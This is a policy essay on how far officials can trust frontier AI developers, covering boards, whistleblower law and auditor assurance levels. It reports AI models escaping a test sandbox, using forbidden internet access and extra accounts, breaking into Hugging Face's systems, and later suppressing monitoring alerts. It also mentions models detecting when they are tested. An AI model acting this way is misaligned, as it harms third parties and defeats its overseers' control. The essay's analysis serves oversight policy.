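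The proposed federal Frontier Act would have the government license the assessors. If the government caught an assessor approving bad work, it could end the assessor's business, so the assessor would have more to lose than a client. Licensing would also stop a company from hiring a friendly but unqualified newcomer. But it doesn't determine who chooses each company's assessor, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that Congress should settle that too. An administration could also refuse a licence to an assessor whose politics it disliked, so the criteria would need to be public and open to challenge in court.

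Miles Brundage, who was lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants auditors to state how much assurance their work provides, on a scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is an audit of limited length, and AAL-4 is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. This proposal would work with or without licensing.

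A six-week review and a year of work inside the company can currently both be called independent assessments, and a busy legislator may not notice the difference. A common scale of assurance levels would make the difference obvious. Legislators could also require a higher level where more is at stake, such as for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Somebody would still have to check that auditors did not claim a higher level than their work justified.

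## Do a company's board and its employees' freedom to speak earn trust?

Boards and employees give policymakers some reason to trust AI companies, but less than the companies' founding documents suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given people outside management some power to put safety ahead of profit, though there is no public sign that anyone has used it to stop a release. Employees have revealed problems that their companies kept quiet about. But those who speak out can lose money or their careers, and the law protects only some of them.

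Policymakers examine how a company works internally because its promises mean little if nobody there can enforce them against commercial pressure. Suppose a safety team finds a serious problem a week before a launch, just after a competitor has released a better model. The company's safety framework may require it to wait. Whether it waits depends on whether the company has someone who can overrule the chief executive and who hears about the problem in time.

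### Who can overrule the chief executive?

OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its stockholders, but directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation also weigh the interests of people the company affects and a public mission written into its charter (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

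Anthropic decided that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the law lets directors consider the public but does not make them answer to it. Only stockholders can sue directors for badly balancing the public's interests against their own, and Delaware courts must accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

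OpenAI and Anthropic therefore gave more specific powers to other bodies.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business | Nearly all its members also sat on the business's board when the structure took effect |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | Its full powers are in documents that are not public |
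| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect three of seven directors and nominate a fourth | It cannot dismiss the chief executive |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters | They cannot elect a majority of the board |

### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the whole company. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

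The board had the legal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with little left in it. Policymakers who study a company's charter should therefore also ask who could ruin the company by leaving, and what those people stand to gain.

The firing is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. In March 2024 OpenAI said that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the firing and attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. If the summary is right, the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, and nobody knows whether the staff would have backed Altman if it had been trying to.

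The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who resigned, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, in which case it would have had no chance to stop the release.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and worked on charitable projects in areas such as health and education.

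Two state officials were able to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) puts it. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. In October 2025, after Delaware had spent more than a year on its review, both agreed not to oppose a revised plan. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions that included these:

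- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

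The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the nonprofit to give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the control or mission of the business. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court will settle any disputes.

The memorandum is also an unusually clear example of officials relying on a company's word. The attorney general's office wrote that it was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told it. But it protected itself by making its decision on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing important. The White House has no comparable protection under its 2026 accord with AI companies.

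Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI's original plan, called the result a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but found several weaknesses. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. And the nonprofit will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed.

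Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He had a point about the record, but an attorney general now meets the company's executives every quarter, which did not happen under the old board.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, gave the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken their promises to him in order to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and send up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Ruwitch (2026).

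After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

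Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out that the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. An official would therefore be wrong to treat the company as cleared or Musk's allegations as proven.

The evidence is more useful than the verdict because much of the testimony concerned Altman's integrity. In a deposition for the case, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed that before the firing he had written a long memo to other directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also admitted that he knew some of this only secondhand. The case also revealed private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried that claiming to be committed to the nonprofit would prove to be a lie if OpenAI became a for-profit company a few months later. OpenAI said Musk had taken the notes out of context.

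Policymakers would probably never have seen this material without a lawsuit. But they can't count on donors to enforce a nonprofit's promises. Musk waited too long to sue, and he was also a competitor who would have gained from OpenAI's defeat. The attorneys general are better placed to enforce those promises because they act for the public and now have the terms in writing.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock listing

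Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to insulate safety decisions from investors. The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. It holds a single special share that lets it choose directors.

During OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there, and its general counsel told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). This may reassure investors, but it also means the trustees can't quickly stop a chief executive who is making a dangerous mistake.

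To replace Dario Amodei, the trustees would have to work through the board, which has seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes how the company fills the seats. The Trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding a majority of the shareholder votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If all seven directors voted, the Trust's three would need one more vote. It could come from the seventh director, whom the trustees can't replace on their own.

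The founders' power comes from another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four founders can decide. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

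Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its directors still have to balance profit against the public benefit, but the listing made it easier for stockholders to sue them over that balance. Stockholders need at least 2% of the shares to bring such a case in an unlisted public benefit corporation, but only $2 million worth in a listed one, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. But courts still defer heavily to directors in these cases.

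As a listed company, Anthropic also has to report its finances publicly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that this openness could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. However, investors mainly want to know about risks to the company, which may differ from risks to everyone else.

Ordinary shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic move faster, since they will never have more than 49.9% of the vote. But the company's spending commitments still give it a reason to hurry. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that it has committed to spend roughly $500 billion on chips and data centres, most of which it owes whether or not it uses them. Spread over ten years, that would be $50 billion a year, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic held back an important model,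 it would lose sales and still owe most of that money.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each holds more than 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. An official who trusts Anthropic's structure is therefore trusting the seven founders much more than the five trustees.

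### Has a board ever stopped a release?

Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's Trust appears to have blocked a model. OpenAI itself held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic itself limited access to Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, but neither company seems to have said that its board forced the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic also told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety, though that may also have been a sensible business choice.

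A veto can be useful even if nobody has used it, because managers who expect a refusal may fix a model before the committee sees it. But a committee that approved everything out of leniency would leave the same public record. California's attorney general could use the quarterly meetings to ask how often OpenAI's committee has demanded changes, and OpenAI could publish the number without revealing secrets.

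Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article on AI companies' governance, propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised board committees. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If legislators made such committees compulsory, they should also specify their powers. A committee that can halt a release and question staff directly would give officials much more assurance than one that only receives reports from management.

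### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

Employees often know about a problem before directors do, but until 2024 OpenAI made it financially risky for them to talk about it after they left. In May of that year, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. The company then released former employees from the agreements.

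While these agreements were in force, officials could learn little about how well a company was run from its former employees' silence. Those employees might have had little to complain about, or they might have been afraid to complain.

A critic's post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic, like OpenAI, put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after OpenAI was criticised. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was removing such terms from its standard agreements.

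In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would stop enforcing its non-disparagement agreements, how employees could raise concerns, and whether the company would keep its promise of computing power for safety research. OpenAI replied that it had removed the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Also in July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from going to regulators. The senators could not easily check OpenAI's answers, but employees who knew of the letter could have contradicted any that were false.

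Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that this leaves a gap in protection at AI companies, because many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors at least quarterly. That should help directors learn of problems that managers would prefer to keep from them.

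But SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws for protection. The rules also don't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, whatever their role, and let them report to Congress. It would also protect anyone who reported a company's failure to respond to a specific and substantial danger, even if the company had broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

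### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had researched pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

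*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases.

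More lawmakers responded to safety warnings from Anthropic researchers than to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amy Klobuchar wanted the AI bill she was writing with Senate majority leader John Thune to require companies to test their models with government experts. Other Democrats, including Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, also called for new rules. Fewer Republicans joined them, but Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI.

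Coxon's evidence was narrower than this reaction might suggest. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the company might do as the pressure grew. He also said models were becoming harder to monitor and now routinely recognised when they were being tested. Outside evaluators could check that claim, but his forecast of catastrophe is a judgment on which well-informed people disagree.

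Coxon was probably sincere. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak, and he had nothing to gain from making the company's products sound powerful. He could still have been mistaken.

A resignation in protest is, by itself, weak evidence against a company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, by Mowshowitz's figures. If one employee in a thousand at a perfectly responsible company of that size quit in public protest each year, the company would still have about five such resignations. Officials should give more weight to what a departing employee reports and to whether documents or colleagues support it.

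In his reply, Hubinger publicly agreed with serious criticism of Anthropic while still working there, which suggests that its staff have some freedom to speak. However, Anthropic itself warns that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee may risk little by agreeing that the technology is dangerous. That freedom would be tested more if an employee reported that the company had skipped a particular safety test and hidden the fact.

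SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably not have covered Coxon, because he worked on pretraining and raised his concerns on X. To question more people like him in private, an official would need a law that protected researchers on any team. The official could then ask about particular events, such as which checks the company shortened before a launch and who approved the cuts.

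## What happens to policymakers' trust after a serious lapse?

After a serious lapse, policymakers tend to ask for a company's records instead of accepting its account, but not all of them decide to regulate. A lapse is a broken promise, a concealed fact or a failure of control that bears on whether officials can rely on a company. After OpenAI's lapse in July 2026, officials from both parties opened inquiries, and California eventually sued. The White House had the same facts but chose to let AI companies police themselves.

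### How OpenAI's account grew

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own tests.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate, and the next day they found evidence that their own models were responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

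OpenAI disclosed the attack soon after learning of it. But in its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without giving a date. The alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and about a week after the worst of the attack, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected its models' attack while it was happening.

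OpenAI disclosed more over the following weeks. On 28 July it added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. In early August its staff told a security conference that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It acknowledged that an internal team had seen a model getting forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests. It had also not been running its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

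Companies normally learn more as they investigate, and officials would have been angrier if OpenAI had said nothing until late August. But they could not tell which facts OpenAI had just discovered and which it had just decided to admit. A company can make this clearer by publishing the date it learned each fact, as OpenAI did for some of them.

Outside reviewers also could not establish when OpenAI knew that something was wrong, because they did not examine the warning signs in May or OpenAI's own investigation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to MeriTalk (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI defined 7 to 13 July as the relevant period. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity and published 91 pages on how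 the models had behaved.

In a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the reviewers wrote that, apart from noted exceptions, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details about the main model involved. Both could be right, because the reviewers were studying how the models behaved, while Hawley wanted to know how the company had behaved.

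### What officials asked for and what they got

The first big official response came from 15 Republican state attorneys general. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her colleagues told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could test them safely. OpenAI and the government use such tests to learn whether a model is dangerous, so stopping them for long would leave officials knowing less.

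| Who asked | What they wanted | Known outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 15 attorneys general, 3 August | Preserved records, protection for whistleblowers, an end to such tests | Alabama issued its own subpoena on 24 August; no findings appear to be public |
| Greg Casar and other House members, 10 August | Information about the incident | OpenAI pointed to published material; Casar wrote again |
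| Senator Hawley, 9 September | Documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October | A hearing on 30 September; no written answers appear to be public |
| Senator Chris Van Hollen, 10 September | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information about the risks of OpenAI's models | No agreement appears to be public |
| California's attorney general, September | Documents, under subpoena | A lawsuit on 16 November; no ruling yet |

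OpenAI mostly answered by pointing to what it had already published. In a follow-up letter, Casar noted that the company's reply had referred him to the conference talk, the blog post, the outside review and technical reports. According to Scripps News, when Hawley and Van Hollen made their requests, a spokesperson told the press that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

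A published report informs everyone, unlike a private briefing, but the company still chooses what to include, as OpenAI did with its blog posts. Officials open an inquiry to get information the company has not published, and a subpoena lets them choose what to demand.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was the least satisfied. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to.

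Thirteen months before the lawsuit, Bonta's office had let OpenAI restructure while relying "solely" on what the company told it. The lawsuit is about the clearest sign available that a policymaker has stopped taking OpenAI's word. Yet Bonta still depends on OpenAI's own count for his most striking number, the 80 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

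Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would come to about $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, though a court might count differently. Bonta has also asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from misconduct, and these remedies could matter much more.

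OpenAI also damaged its relations with some of the people officials hoped to hear from. On 1 October news emerged that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. According to The Insider, Korbak said OpenAI had attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said it does not fire people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but either way the remaining staff have reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

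### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The break-in did not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, so OpenAI did not have to report it to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

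The second reason is more debatable. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover any deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to show the higher catastrophic risk, and no court seems to have considered the argument.

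Legislators had a sensible reason to exempt tests. Developers test models partly to provoke bad behaviour, and if they had to report every instance, they would flood the state with reports or test less. But a test that stays inside the lab is very different from one that reaches another company's servers. Legislators could keep the exemption but end it as soon as a model gets into any system its developer has no permission to use.

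Even a broader law would not have required public disclosure. Developers report critical incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and KQED notes that no law requires them to announce these incidents publicly, although California requires companies to announce data breaches.

Members of Congress nearly repeated the gap in reporting requirements. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that their draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the incident. The draft required developers to report only a short list of events that happened outside "structured testing". OpenAI could therefore have argued that the bill did not require it to report the incident the sponsors cited.

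### Apologies and denials

A company's response to a lapse also affects how much trust it recovers. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004) reports two experiments on whether an apology or a denial restores more trust.

Participants took the role of a manager hiring an accountant and watched a recorded job interview in which the recruiter brought up an accusation that the candidate had filed an incorrect tax return in a previous job. In one version, the candidate had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In the other, the candidate had done it deliberately to please an important client, a failure of integrity. The candidate either apologised and accepted responsibility or denied the accusation. Participants then rated how much they trusted the candidate.

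Candidates accused of incompetence recovered more trust by apologising, while those accused of dishonesty recovered more by denying it. In the second experiment, participants also saw later evidence that the candidate was guilty or innocent. Guilty candidates did better if they had apologised, and innocent ones if they had denied the accusation.

Kim and colleagues argue that people judge failures of competence and honesty differently. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that the person will learn from it. But people assume that honest people hardly ever cheat, so they take an apology for cheating as confirmation that the person is dishonest.

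Suppose an official thinks a company is 70% likely to be competent and 70% likely to be honest. If 20% of competent companies and 60% of incompetent ones would lose control of a test like this, the incident lowers the official's estimate of competence to 44%. If 2% of honest companies and 40% of dishonest ones would mislead a regulator, proof that the company had done so would lower the estimate of honesty to 10%.

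The experiments are only a rough guide to policymaking. Participants judged one imaginary person shortly after watching a video and had nothing to lose, whereas an attorney general deals with a large organisation for years and can demand its documents. The results also show which responses regain trust, but not whether that trust is deserved. A careless company can apologise just as well as a careful one, and a dishonest company has the most to gain from a denial. Officials who know this should pay less attention to the wording of a company's response and more to its records.

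### Incompetence or dishonesty?

Policymakers disagreed about which kind of failure had occurred. The 15 attorneys general did not specify, blaming OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) used the same words when announcing a subpoena about possible breaches of consumer protection law.

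Others accused OpenAI of more than incompetence. According to Solender and Curi's *Scoop* (2026), Hawley wrote that the company had known its models were misbehaving and let the tests continue anyway, which he called "reckless". In a letter to Altman the same day, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited both evidence of much wider misbehaviour than OpenAI had disclosed and reports that it had restricted the outside audit. Bonta went furthest, calling the company's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, a complaint about the company's regard for the public.

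OpenAI's response has roughly matched the approach that worked best in the experiments. It apologised, or nearly did, for the failure of competence, writing that its models' behaviour "fell well short" of what it wanted and that the incident should never have happened. It rejected the suggestion of dishonesty. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent" effort to understand the problem and that California was singling it out for a challenge every major lab had identified.

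Much depends on what OpenAI's leaders knew before July. If the team that noticed the problem in May never made its importance clear to them, OpenAI managed its own warnings badly but may have been honest. If they understood the danger while assuring the public that they tested models under strict controls, as Bonta alleges, they misled people. OpenAI's account supports the first version, and nobody outside the company has published enough evidence to confirm or refute it. Bonta's lawyers may find that evidence if the case goes ahead. If it contradicts OpenAI, the second experiment suggests that OpenAI's denial will have made the loss of trust worse.

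Officials can assess OpenAI's competence sooner, because it has made specific changes. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff now have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. An outside evaluator could check the alert logs to see whether staff follow the 30-minute rule.

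Later events make it hard to tell how well the changes are working. On 28 September OpenAI paused training for a second time, after its agents behaved unpredictably on US government websites. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The repairs may have failed, or better monitoring may have uncovered old problems. To help tell which, officials should ask when each incident happened as well as when OpenAI found it.

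### What the incident changed in policy

The attorneys general and Hawley opened their inquiries because of the break-in, and California's lawsuit would probably not exist without it. It is much harder to show that the break-in changed what policymakers wanted, because most of the proposals they discussed in September predated it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month also makes the effects of the two events hard to separate.

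The most important negotiation was between Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Reuters reported in mid-September that they were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model, and a ban on states enforcing some of their own AI laws. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and the strength of the duty would depend on that definition.

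This bill builds on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Their work began before the incident, though the incident probably made it more urgent. Thune was unsure whether the bill would make any progress.

A duty of care would make officials less dependent on companies' promises. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to follow the plan it wrote. A duty of care would have required OpenAI to show that running these tests without its usual monitoring was reasonable, whatever its plan said.

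Twenty advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, they said that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Several of the groups had wanted binding rules for years, so for them the incident was mostly a better example of why such rules were needed.

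In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also called for mandatory national regulation, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI had already called for binding rules and compulsory testing on 2 June, before the break-in. Officials should therefore not treat the September statement as a change of position, though the incident may have influenced some of its details.

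Roll Call reports that President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Two weeks later, Trump and the companies signed the White House accord. The accord had some effect on OpenAI, which said in a blog post quoted by ITPro that its agreements with outside assessors supported its commitments under the accord.

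Fear of losing to China is a reason for light regulation whether or not one trusts OpenAI, so Trump and Johnson were not necessarily expressing trust in the company. The incident could even have strengthened the case for relying on existing law, since California sued without a new AI statute.

The day after the signing, Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted AI developers to pay for the harm their products cause, like other manufacturers. Blumenthal pointed out that companies could stop being "morally bound" by the accord. But in 2025 the two senators had already proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI, so their concern also predated the incident. The incident seems to have prompted policymakers to act on existing doubts more often than it created new ones.

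### Companies that stay silent

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their AI systems got into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not, though KQED noted that they could still have had such incidents.

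A company's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't had a serious escape. Suppose an official thinks that 60% of frontier developers have had one and that half of those would disclose it. If a company discloses nothing, the probability that it has had one falls only from 60% to 43%.

Incident counts can mislead even more. If two companies each had 100 losses of control, and one detected 80 while the other detected 10, the company with better monitoring would look eight times worse. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 is alarming, but an official can't compare it with other companies' figures without knowing how closely each company monitored its systems.

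OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out therefore has some merit. But OpenAI deserves less credit for disclosing the Hugging Face break-in than for disclosing the incidents that no outsider had noticed. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the FBI, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret.

OpenAI told the attorney general how many losses of control it had recorded, and that number then featured prominently in a lawsuit against it. Other developers will have noticed that a company that kept no count would have had no number to disclose. If officials punish candour more than ignorance, companies will report less and do less of the monitoring that makes reporting possible.

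### Protected reporting

One remedy is to require companies to report incidents but limit how officials can use the reports against them. Since 1976, for example, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

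Suppose reporting an incident costs an AI company 10 in bad publicity and legal fees. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it 30. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the company stays quiet. If protection cut the cost of reporting to 4, the company would report. Officials could get the same result by doubling the cost of being caught, which would raise the expected cost of silence to 12.

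Combining heavy penalties for concealment with protection for companies that report incidents is probably best, because each has a weakness. Penalties do little when outsiders are unlikely to find out, and a company can avoid them by not looking for incidents. If reporting removed all consequences, a company would have less reason to prevent incidents and could use a report to shield itself from a lawsuit it deserved.

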